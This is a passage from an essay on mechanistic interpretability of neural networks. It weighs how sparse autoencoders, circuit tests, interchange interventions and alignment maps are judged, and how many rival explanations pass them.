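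Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with equal reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. Narrow dictionaries contained small fragments of digits, and very wide ones contained something close to whole digits from the data set. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its atoms looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

Description length can also reverse the verdict on French legal text. If the sender codes each atom separately as on or off, an atom that is active with probability p costs

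H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. In the two-atom dictionary each atom is active on two activations out of three, and the total is 2 × H(2/3), or 1.84 bits. In the three-atom dictionary each is active on one out of three, and the total is 3 × H(1/3), or 2.75 bits. The description with separate features for French and legal text is now the shorter. This is not a blanket prohibition on combined atoms. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that when two features are strongly correlated, a third atom for their combination does save bits.

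Hierarchies also do better when simplicity is measured in bits. A nested scheme first sends whether an animal is present and, only if it is, whether the animal is a bird. Ayonrinde and colleagues prove that this always takes fewer bits than a flat scheme with separate atoms for "bird" and "animal other than a bird". If half of the inputs contain animals and half of those are birds, the nested scheme takes 1.5 bits on average and the flat one 1.62. But the nested scheme never has a lower L0, so the two measures of simplicity conflict over hierarchical structure, which sparse training removes.

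### Does simplicity depend on the language?

An old objection to using simplicity as a guide to truth is that simplicity depends on the language of description. The combination "French legal text" looks simple only in a language that has a single word for it. Sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates in the same way. In neuron coordinates, the atom (1, 0) has one non-zero entry and the diagonal atom has two, but in diagonal coordinates these counts are reversed.

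In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of entities it posits, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures may rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define length in bits relative to a background theory, and they concede that it is often unclear what counts as one entity. The dispute between pluralists and monists about dictionaries is almost entirely about which directions count as single entities.

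The French and legal example shows the dependence. The table gives the code length per activation, excluding the code for the dictionary, under three ways of coding the same data.

| Coding scheme | Two atoms | Three atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Each atom coded separately as on or off | 1.84 bits | 2.75 bits |
| The whole pattern of active atoms coded at once | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| L0 × (7 + log₂ D) | 10.7 bits | 8.6 bits |

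Two atoms take fewer bits than three under the first scheme. Under the second, they take the same number, because there are three equally frequent patterns either way and choosing one of them takes log₂ 3 bits. The third scheme suits activations that also vary in overall strength, so every active atom needs a 7-bit coefficient. Three atoms then take fewer bits, because with two atoms French legal text needs an extra coefficient, which takes more bits than adding a third atom.

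More data will not bring the schemes in the table into agreement, because the differences between them recur with every activation. A gap of 0.9 bits per activation becomes a gap of 900 million bits over a billion activations. Defenders of simplicity usually reply that the choice of language hardly matters with enough data, since switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed amount, however much data the program has to produce. But that theorem is about the shortest program of any kind, which nobody can compute, and the schemes in the table are much more restricted.

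The objection is weaker against the exclusions at the extremes. The lookup table does worse than its competitors under all three schemes once the message has to include the dictionary. One could devise a language with a short name for each stored activation, but the receiver would need a glossary as long as the dictionary it replaced. A relativist can insist that the receiver already knows the glossary, but this assumes that the receiver already has the data. The message would then convey nothing new, which makes it a poor model of an explanation.

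A pluralist might therefore reject any description that loses under every reasonable coding scheme and tolerate those whose ranking changes from one scheme to another. But the pluralist then has to say which schemes are reasonable. Ayonrinde and colleagues defend separate coding by a requirement they call independent additivity. It says that a person should be able to understand each feature without keeping track of the others, so that the explanation of several features together is the sum of their separate explanations. This is sensible, but it rests on the limits of human readers, and a network may well compute with parts that people can't understand one at a time.

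How the network's later layers respond to French legal text could provide a better reason to choose between the schemes. A scheme that codes French and legal text separately follows the computation if those layers respond to French in the same way whether or not the text is legal, but not if they single out the combination. Testing this requires changing the French component, leaving the legal one as it was, and observing what the network does, because the activations alone do not show which is the case.

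## Intervention tests and the number of explanations that pass them

In an intervention test, researchers change something inside a network and observe the output. Many researchers consider these tests stricter than reconstruction, because part of an activation can have no effect on what the network does.

### Causes as difference-makers

Such tests usually take their philosophical basis from the account of causation in James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, possibly with other variables held fixed at particular values. An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. A falling barometer reading predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not produce one, so the reading does not cause the storm.

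Neural networks suit this account unusually well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a network as a causal model whose variables are its activations, with known functions linking each activation to earlier ones. A researcher can set any activation to any value and rerun the network on the same input, which is seldom possible in biology or medicine.

In a network, the equivalent of the barometer would be a direction that indicates whether a text is French but that no later layer reads. A dictionary with an atom in this direction might reconstruct the activations very well. But changing the activations along this direction would not change the output, so an intervention test would reject the claim that the network uses it. This result depends on what the later layers do, so the test excludes decompositions because of facts about the network, as a pluralist's criteria must.

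### Ablation and circuit error

The simplest intervention is ablation, which overwrites a component's output with an uninformative value. To test a circuit, a researcher runs the full network on an input, runs it again with everything outside the circuit ablated, and compares the answers. Repeating this over a set of inputs gives the circuit error:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree) / (all inputs).

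A circuit with zero error is sufficient for the behaviour. The converse test ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the network, to check whether the circuit is necessary.

The result of an intervention test depends on the replacement value. Researchers may use zero, the component's average, or its value on another input. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version of the last option, in which researchers change a key word in the prompt (for example, the year 1973 to 1901) and copy activations from the altered run. Zero is the most controversial choice because a component may never have produced that value in training, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) notes.

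An experiment in Yavuz (2026), *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows that setting neurons to zero can be misleading about what information they carry. A small language model answered two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the correct answer's lead over the alternative by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they took on other capital questions also had almost no effect, because those values hardly varied between questions. Zeroing had removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, and there was no sign that it had removed information about Paris. In Woodward's terms, the neurons are a cause of the lead's size, but the experiment gives no reason to call them a cause of the model's choosing Paris over Stockholm.

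### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests a more detailed claim than ablation does. It requires an algorithm with named variables and a mapping that locates each variable in the network. Suppose that a network computes XOR, and that someone proposes the algorithm "at least one, and not both", with certain neurons carrying the value of "not both". The test has four steps:

- Run the network on a source input, such as (0, 1), and record the activations of those neurons.
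- Run it on a base input, such as (1, 1), but overwrite the neurons with the recorded activations.
- Make the same exchange in the algorithm. On (1, 1), "at least one" is 1 and "not both" is 0. The source supplies a value of 1 for "not both", so the algorithm now outputs 1 instead of 0.
- Check whether the network also outputs 1.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such exchanges on which the two agree. For a single variable,

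IIA = (pairs of base and source on which network and algorithm agree) / (all pairs of base and source).

Two binary inputs have four possible combinations, and therefore 16 pairs of combinations. A mapping is perfect if its IIA is 1 for every variable.

This test can distinguish algorithms that give the same output on every input. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, both variables in "at least one, and not both" are 1 on both inputs, so replacing either one's base value with its source value leaves the output at 1. In "the first without the second, or the second without the first", the same replacement changes "the first without the second" from 1 to 0, and the output becomes 0. How much a perfect score proves also depends on which mappings the researcher allows.

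### Two pathways to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a tiny system for which circuit error and interchange interventions lead to different conclusions. The input X is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B. Y therefore always equals X, and either copy alone would be enough to produce it, which philosophers call overdetermination.

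There are four candidate circuits: {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty one. We run a circuit by setting every node outside it to 0. Under {A}, B is 0 and Y = A = X. Under {B}, A is 0 and Y = B = X. Running {A, B} ablates nothing. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1, so its error is p. The other three reproduce the behaviour perfectly.

A preference for small circuits eliminates {A, B} but cannot choose between {A} and {B}. Swapping the two nodes leaves the system exactly as it was, so any measure of simplicity that treats them alike must give them the same score. Stricter definitions of minimality don't help. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four:

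- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component whose removal breaks it.
- A locally minimal circuit breaks if it loses any single component.
- A subset-minimal circuit breaks if it loses any group of components.
- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of all the circuits that work.

The differences matter in practice because a search that discards components one at a time can stop at a locally minimal circuit of three components when one of them would be enough on its own. But {A} and {B} are each minimal in all four senses.

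Removing single nodes from the full system is no better, because removing either A or B alone leaves the output unchanged, which wrongly suggests that neither matters. Woodward's account avoids that conclusion because it lets us hold other variables fixed. With B held at 0, changing A changes Y, so A is a cause, and the same argument applies to B.

Now suppose X is 0 and the researcher sets one node to 1. This is an interchange intervention, because 1 is the value the node takes on the other input. A circuit predicts no effect from changing a node it leaves out.

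| Circuit | Error on ordinary inputs | Output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | p | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full system | – | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the full system, so the task is now identifiable. When some explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but cannot increase it. The reverse holds for dropping questions.

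A pluralist who accepted both {A} and {B} because each had zero error would have been wrong. They looked like rivals only because the test was too weak, and the better explanation was the larger circuit, which was rejected for not being minimal. The useful interventions were obvious in this example, but in a large network, where backup pathways may operate only on some inputs, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

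### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network trained to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran every circuit on its own and found 85 with zero error. They then interpreted each of these circuits by assigning every neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations, which gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit and 45,543 in total. Starting from two algorithms for XOR, they searched for groups of neurons that could carry the intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each algorithm. A mapping is perfect if its IIA is 1, and minimal if no other perfect mapping subsumes it. In both searches, neither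 the algorithm nor its location was unique.

Larger networks had far more explanations. As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that leave out a large share of the network.

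Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but adding more gates after that made no significant difference. They had expected the number to fall, since a network with more tasks should have less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks, which gives some reason to hope that they have fewer redundant explanations per neuron than a network trained on XOR alone, but they also have vastly more neurons.

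To test a more realistic case, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST data set. They could not enumerate the circuits in the whole network, so they searched only its last layers, which have three inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. This small piece had 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can be combined with each of these, so if the earlier layers have at least one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

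Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. This result is less damaging than finding sentiment features in an untrained network, because these networks do compute the gate. But it shows that passing the tests is not evidence of anything that training produced.

### How many candidates fail

We can learn little about how selective a criterion is from the number of circuits that pass it unless we also know how many fail. If 85 circuits pass, the number that failed could be five or five million.

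Counting the possible circuits gives an estimate of the pass rate for the XOR network. There are 262,144 ways to select from its 18 connections, and 9,625 of these use both inputs and give every selected hidden neuron both an incoming and an outgoing connection. If those are the candidates, the 85 perfect circuits make up 0.9 per cent. The same calculation for the end of the MNIST network gives about 3 per cent. Requiring zero circuit error therefore excludes nearly all candidates, but the test is still undemanding, because XOR has only four input cases and a circuit with random outputs would pass one time in 16.

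In another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues found perfect mappings for only four of the 56 logical formulas for XOR that they listed. All four combine "at least one" with "not both". Two are the same statement rewritten by a standard rule of logic, and the other two redundantly check "at least one" a second time. The four formulas have 12 perfect mappings between them, and all 12 put "both", or its negation, in the same neuron. The mappings differ in which of the other two neurons in that layer carries "at least one", and the longer formulas leave a similar choice open in the next layer. In this network, testing with IIA therefore narrowed the candidates to one algorithm, apart from its wording, and nearly to one location.

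The interpretations of circuits are also less diverse than one might expect from their number. The same network had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. For one circuit, Méloux and colleagues list all 24, and the first two differ only in the gate they assign to the output neuron. One has "not the first input", and the other has "the second input and not the first". These gates disagree only when both inputs are 0, and on this interpretation of the earlier neurons that never happens in normal operation. Forcing both inputs to 0 would show which gate describes the network better. As with the two pathways, the interpretations tie because the tests left out an intervention that could distinguish them.

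Many networks were tested in the basic set-up, and they had on average about 10 perfect mappings and 107,000 circuit interpretations. This comparison is rough because the two searches count different things and the search for mappings began from a restricted list of algorithms. Still, requiring the right response to interventions seems to exclude many more explanations than requiring consistency with ordinary activations.

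Pluralists need criteria of roughly this kind, which most candidates fail and more than one passes. They also need the candidates that pass to be real alternatives, and a list of formulas does not show whether they are. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this principle, the two formulas that differ only by a rule of logic count as one interpretation.

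Sun and Toneva developed a way to estimate such equivalence by comparing the activations of many implementations. They tested it on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six hand-built interpretations, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 implementations of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, different sorting interpretations scored 0.43 on average against one another, but only 0.01 against the counting ones. Listing all six as equally distinct would hide this difference.

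### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues argue that, from a pragmatic point of view, several explanations may be acceptable if each supports prediction, control or decisions. They cite a dispute over whether a method for finding variables in activations had misrepresented the mechanism by activating dormant pathways. Part of the defence was that the explanation still allowed people to predict and manipulate the network. That defence is good enough for an instrumentalist, but a pluralist who thinks that explanations describe the network's parts still needs to know whether the pathways were dormant.

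For those who do want a unique explanation, perhaps because understanding seems to require one, Méloux and colleagues consider stricter criteria. They doubt that simplicity is enough, since it seems wrong to dismiss an entirely different explanation for having one more node, and sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They see more promise in the full theory of causal abstraction, which IIA implements only in part. The full theory requires the algorithm to account for all of the network's states and requires a causal justification for leaving a component out. This would disqualify {A} in the two-pathway example, because B is also active. Another option is to require an explanation to pass many different tests.

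They also accept that it may be impossible to find a unique explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so no experiment can decide between them. Explanations of networks might be underdetermined in the same way. The enumeration does not establish this, however, because further interventions would break many of the ties it found.

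### Evidence from language models

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for rivals to a circuit they have already found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this in GPT-2 by penalising a new circuit for reusing connections from an earlier one. For the task of identifying an indirect object, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both scored 100 per cent with everything else set to zero. The two shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of all the connections in either circuit, which is close to what chance would produce. Across 20 runs of the search, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has many distinct mechanisms and that no single circuit counts as the mechanism.

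In their own data, however, the 11 shared connections still achieved over 90 per cent accuracy when run alone, and three of them achieved 86.7 per cent. Deleting those three from the circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, about the level of guessing. Most of the hundreds of connections on which the circuits differ may therefore contribute little, and the low overlap exaggerates the disagreement. Chen and colleagues reply that the full model can lose any one of the three connections with almost no effect, and that they found good circuits without any of the three when they searched separately for each of the task's two sentence patterns. These results are better evidence for alternative mechanisms than the low overlap is.

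The number of rival explanations also depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits trained only to give the right answer with circuits trained to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6 per cent under the easier requirement and 34 per cent under the harder one. The harder requirement reduced the disagreement, as in the two-pathway example, but did not remove it.

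Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits imply different computations. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure, yet connections found for rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the word-frequency groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. In interchange interventions, activations from one group could replace those from another. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the rules. Their result favours a single mechanism with many descriptions, at least at the level of connections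 between whole components.

Some alternatives look more substantial at the level of single neurons. Yavuz asked three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, who the main character is, the models answered Simba instead. This kind of switch occurred in 28 of 32 cases with selected neurons and in none with random ones. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each reverse the model's preference. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, so some of the apparent redundancy may only mean that a small change in activations was enough to reverse the preference.

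The granularity of the parts affects what a successful test shows. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits built from whole components recur across examples of a task, but different tasks also share most of them. Circuits built from neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

Strict tests can also reject circuits that researchers have accepted for years. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues checked six published circuits for three properties: the circuit performs as well as the model, removing it eliminates all information relevant to the task, and it has no unnecessary connections. Two circuits built into a model by hand passed all three tests. Of the four discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed one test, and the other two, the well-known circuit for indirect objects and a circuit for comparing years, failed all three. The discovered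 circuits were still far better than random selections of connections. When researchers claim that a language model has many valid circuits for a task, they usually mean that many pass a test of sufficiency. Much less is known about how many would pass all three tests.

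## Which mappings between network and algorithm to allow

With enough freedom in choosing the mapping, a researcher can make almost any algorithm pass an interchange test, because the mapping then performs computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Philosophers of mind encountered this problem long before interpretability researchers did.

### Rocks, walls and automata

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. For example, a rock passes through four slightly different physical states over four minutes. If we count the first and third as A and the second and fourth as B, the rock has gone through the same sequence as an automaton that goes through A, B, A, B. John Searle made a similar point in *The Rediscovery of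 the Mind* (1992) about a wall, whose molecules move in so many ways that some pattern among them matches the structure of the word processor WordStar. If these triviality arguments are right, we learn nothing about a brain by learning that it implements some computation.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. The automaton's rules also determine what would have happened from a different state, and nothing ensures that the rock would have followed them. But Chalmers saw that requiring the mapping to hold in those cases too still allows too much. A system that does little more than record its inputs ends up in a different state after every input history, and a mapping can group those states to match any automaton with the same outputs. Chalmers therefore also required that the computation's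 states have several components, that each component correspond to a part of the physical system, and that the causal relations among the parts mirror the computation's rules. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) summarise this condition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* and propose causal abstraction as a precise version of it.

### Alignment maps

In a neural network, Chalmers's parts could be the neurons. Since neurons often make poor parts, researchers usually re-describe the activations first. An alignment map φ is an invertible function that turns a layer's activation h into an equally long list of new variables, φ(h). Each of the algorithm's variables gets its own entries in this list, no entry serves two variables, and some entries may stay unassigned. To exchange one variable, the researcher

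- computes φ(h) for the base input and for the source input;
- overwrites that variable's entries in the base list with those from the source list;
- applies φ⁻¹ to the result, which gives an activation again, and runs the later layers on it.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, relative to a class of allowed maps, if some map in the class makes the network agree with the algorithm after every such exchange, including exchanges of several variables at once.

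For the two-neuron layer, the identity map leaves (2, 2) unchanged, so the parts are the neurons. A 45-degree rotation turns (2, 2) into (2√2, 0), where the first entry is the coefficient of the diagonal atom. Choosing which class of maps to allow therefore involves an assumption about how networks store information. Allowing only the identity map means assuming that each variable has its own neurons, while allowing only linear maps means assuming that each has its own directions.

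Researchers usually find φ with distributed alignment search. They freeze the network, train φ until the outputs after exchanges match the algorithm's predictions, and then measure IIA on exchanges not used in training. Enlarging the class of allowed maps can raise the best achievable IIA but never lower it.

### With no restriction, every algorithm for the task passes

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. Their Theorem 1 says that, for any algorithm and any network, some alignment map makes the network agree with the algorithm on every exchange, given five assumptions:

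- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, and for each possible output, some activation makes the later layers give that output without a tie.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables an entry of its own, in the right order, with at least one entry per layer to spare.
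- The network solves the task.

Under the last assumption, the network and the algorithm both solve the task, so the theorem applies only when they compute the same function. Nobody can use it to find a chess program in a network that adds numbers. But interchange interventions were supposed to distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function, and by this theorem they cannot if every map is allowed.

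The XOR network shows why the theorem holds. We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and choose φ so that the activation for input k becomes (k, k). Either entry alone then identifies the input. We assign the first entry to the variable "not both" and leave the second unassigned. An exchange with (0, 1) as the source and (1, 1) as the base produces (2, 4). No input produces (2, 4) in normal operation, so φ⁻¹ may send it to any activation not already in use. Under the algorithm "at least one, and not both", the output should be 1, so we pick an activation from which the later layers output 1. If we instead assign the first entry to "the first without the second", the output should be 0, so we pick an activation that leads to 0. The other 11 mixed pairs work in the same way, so both algorithms get a perfect score on the same unchanged network.

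The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Countably many inputs give countably many activations, so a single real-valued entry can assign each activation a different number. Because the later layers are continuous, uncountably many activations lead to each output, so an unused one is always available. The proof does not require φ to be continuous, and the map it builds is again the lookup table, now with the right response to every exchange written in beforehand. The assumption that no two inputs share an activation serves the same purpose as Chalmers's record of inputs.

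The assumptions are hard to dismiss. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also proved that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct at every layer. The assumption about outputs can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

### What trained maps achieve

A map that exists may still be impossible to learn from a limited number of examples. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore trained increasingly powerful maps. In their main task, the network is given four short vectors and has to decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. A network with three layers of 16 neurons did this with over 99 per cent accuracy. The researchers tested three algorithms for the task. One computes both equalities and compares them, another computes only the first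 equality and then finishes in a single step, and the third copies the first vector into a variable and does all the computation at the end.

IIA was generally lowest when the parts were the neurons themselves. With linear maps, the two algorithms that compute equalities scored well in the early layers and much worse in the third. With a non-linear map, built from a ten-layer invertible network, the scores were nearly perfect at every layer. The apparent evidence that the network represents these variables in its early layers therefore depended on using linear maps.

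An untrained network is a natural null control because it should score poorly on a discriminating test. With random weights, however, the most powerful maps reached an IIA of over 80 per cent for the algorithm with both equalities, where guessing would give about 50. Simpler maps reached high scores only as training progressed.

The algorithm that copies the first vector stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity, so it may not show that the test can reject an algorithm even when powerful maps are allowed. When they trained the map on 1.28 million exchanges, it scored below 55 per cent even on those, but when they trained it on 1,000, it scored over 99 per cent on them. Among 1.28 million inputs they found no two with the same activation, so the information about the first vector was still there, but training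 had compressed it. In the third layer, the closest activations with the same output were about 0.0003 apart, and the closest with different outputs were about 0.09 apart. The map would have had to separate points that the network had almost merged. The failure therefore does reflect an effect of training on the network, but the researchers chose the map's size, and a larger map might have succeeded.

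The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learn the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The two smallest models had lower alignment scores after training than before. The largest model begins to master the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect alignment scores at every step, including the start. Linear maps scored nearly perfectly only at the end of training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

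These untrained models fall outside the theorem because they do not solve the task. Their perfect scores are possible because nearly all the exchanges are between different inputs. If the source and the base are the same input, the exchange leaves the activation unchanged under any invertible map, so the model gives the same wrong answer as it would without the exchange. A score above the model's ordinary accuracy therefore shows that the map itself has learned some of the task.

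In a further experiment, IIA was low when the test sentences used only names that were absent from the map's training sentences. The map had learned to handle particular names and did not capture a variable for the order of names in general.

### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which cannot store a separate response for every exchange. This restriction also has some basis in how a layer works. After any normalisation step, a layer first multiplies the incoming activation by a matrix, so it can immediately read a variable stored along a direction. It has no such immediate access to a variable that only a ten-layer map can extract.

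But networks also compute non-linear functions over many layers, and researchers have found recurrent networks that store sequences in ways no linear map captures. The choice is then between linear maps, which may miss what a network does, and unrestricted maps, with which one finds whatever one looks for. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Their results with linear maps tracked the Pythia model's accuracy, and they were inclined to count this as support for linearity, but they could not turn the intuition into an argument.

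Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how they can pass intervention tests by connecting two unrelated directions. A discriminative direction separates two kinds of input, whose activations have components along it above d and below −d respectively. A steering direction controls the output, so the network gives one output if the component along it is above t and another if it is below −t. A parasite feature arises when the map uses the discriminative direction to move activations along the steering direction, although the two are causally independent in the network.

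They prove that an invertible linear map can always do this if the two directions are not parallel and

m / s > (M + t) / (2d),

where m is the smallest distance between any activation's steering component and the threshold, M is the largest steering component, and s is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same kind. In short, the two kinds of input have to form tight and well-separated groups. Rotations can do it too, under stricter conditions.

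### An inert neuron that seems to control grammar

In an example adapted from their thought experiment, we add one neuron to a layer of a language model. The neuron records the gender of a sentence's subject, with g = 3 for feminine and g = −3 for masculine, and has no outgoing connections. The model does use another direction in that layer, which represents the subject's number, with n = −1 for singular and n = 1 for plural. The later layers produce "are" if n is positive and "is" if it is negative. The values of (g, n) are (3, −1) for "the woman" and (−3, −1) for "the man", so both take "is".

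Now exchange the component along (1, 1)/√2, with the woman as the source and the man as the base. The source's component is (3 − 1)/√2 = √2, and the base's is (−3 − 1)/√2 = −2√2. Replacing one with the other adds 3√2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (3, 3), so the activation becomes

(−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2).

Since n is now positive, the model continues with "are". The reverse exchange gives (3, −1) − (3, 3) = (0, −4), so the model keeps "is". An exchange between two singular subjects of the same gender changes nothing. On these exchanges, gender seems to control the number of the verb, though the neuron that carries gender affects nothing.

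A rotation can do this only because g is large. If g were ±0.1, exchanging a single direction could raise n to −0.9 at most. A general linear map has no such limit, because it can read along one direction and write along another. In the original example, it could read g and add (1, 1/3) for every unit of difference in g. The man's activation then becomes (−3, −1) + (6, 2) = (3, 1). This is the activation for "the women", so a check for activations the model never produces on its own would find nothing wrong.

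### Parasite features in language models

Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for the same effect in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation and then applies an invertible linear function to the first two entries. The exchange replaces the first of those two entries.

In one experiment, they trained maps to make the subject's gender control the verb's number in Pythia-1B, using 400 sentence pairs for training and 50 for testing. All the subjects were singular. Maps slightly more flexible than rotations had strong effects in many layers, while pure rotations had weaker and less consistent effects. But rotations can have strong effects in other models. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation made the target verb form about 13 times more likely relative to the other, slightly more than the best flexible map did. In Qwen2-1.5B, the figures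 were about 8 for rotations and 17 for flexible maps.

Nobody would propose that a model makes verbs agree with gender, so that result is mainly a warning. The other experiment concerned an algorithm that researchers had taken seriously. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and it might do so using a variable for whether to carry a one. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, replacing the base's value of this variable with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations fail to find such a variable, but the flexible maps appear to.

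Two checks suggest that they had not. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by some other amount, and the exchanges succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every amount from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition has a carry that changes the answer by 7, so the test accepted nine false algorithms as readily as the plausible one. They also removed the two-dimensional plane that the original map had found. The model's accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after they removed random planes. This small drop suggests that the model barely relied on the plane, though models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. These checks don't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in the model, perhaps in a non-linear form.

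As another check, the researchers moved activations to points all over the plane and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the two parasitic cases, the inputs were separated along one diagonal and the outputs along the other, much as gender and number lie on different axes in the small example.

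### An earlier dispute about illusions

Researchers had argued about a narrower version of this problem in 2023 and 2024. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that arises from combining two perpendicular directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, like the gender neuron. The other is dormant, meaning that it does not vary between the inputs but would change the output if activated. An exchange along a direction between the two can activate the dormant one, and Makelov and colleagues argued that an explanation based on such an exchange is unfaithful to the model.

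Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an exchange may be right even if it involves an inert direction. Suppose a model stores grammatical number in two neurons, as (1, 1) for plural and (−1, −1) for singular, and later layers read only the second neuron. The diagonal is then the correct direction for number, although half of it is inert. Atticus Geiger, a co-author of *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, co-wrote the papers on both sides of this debate.

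The reply seems right about inert directions, and it helps locate the fault in the gender example. Both cases use the diagonal and involve a neuron with no effect, but in Wu's kind of case the two neurons vary together when the model runs normally, whereas g and n vary separately. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore place the fault in the connection between unrelated directions, and treat the earlier illusions as a special case. In their account, the discriminative direction may have real effects elsewhere in the model, and the steering direction may be active all the time.

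The diagnosis therefore depends on the phrase "causally independent", which is defined only informally. Two directions are said to generally qualify if they concern unrelated features of the training data, or if movement along one does not affect how the model responds to the other. The first condition is easy to judge for gender and number in English but much harder for the digits of a sum, where an opponent could fairly ask how anyone knows which variables are unrelated before knowing how the model works.

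### Permissive about implementation, strict about explanation

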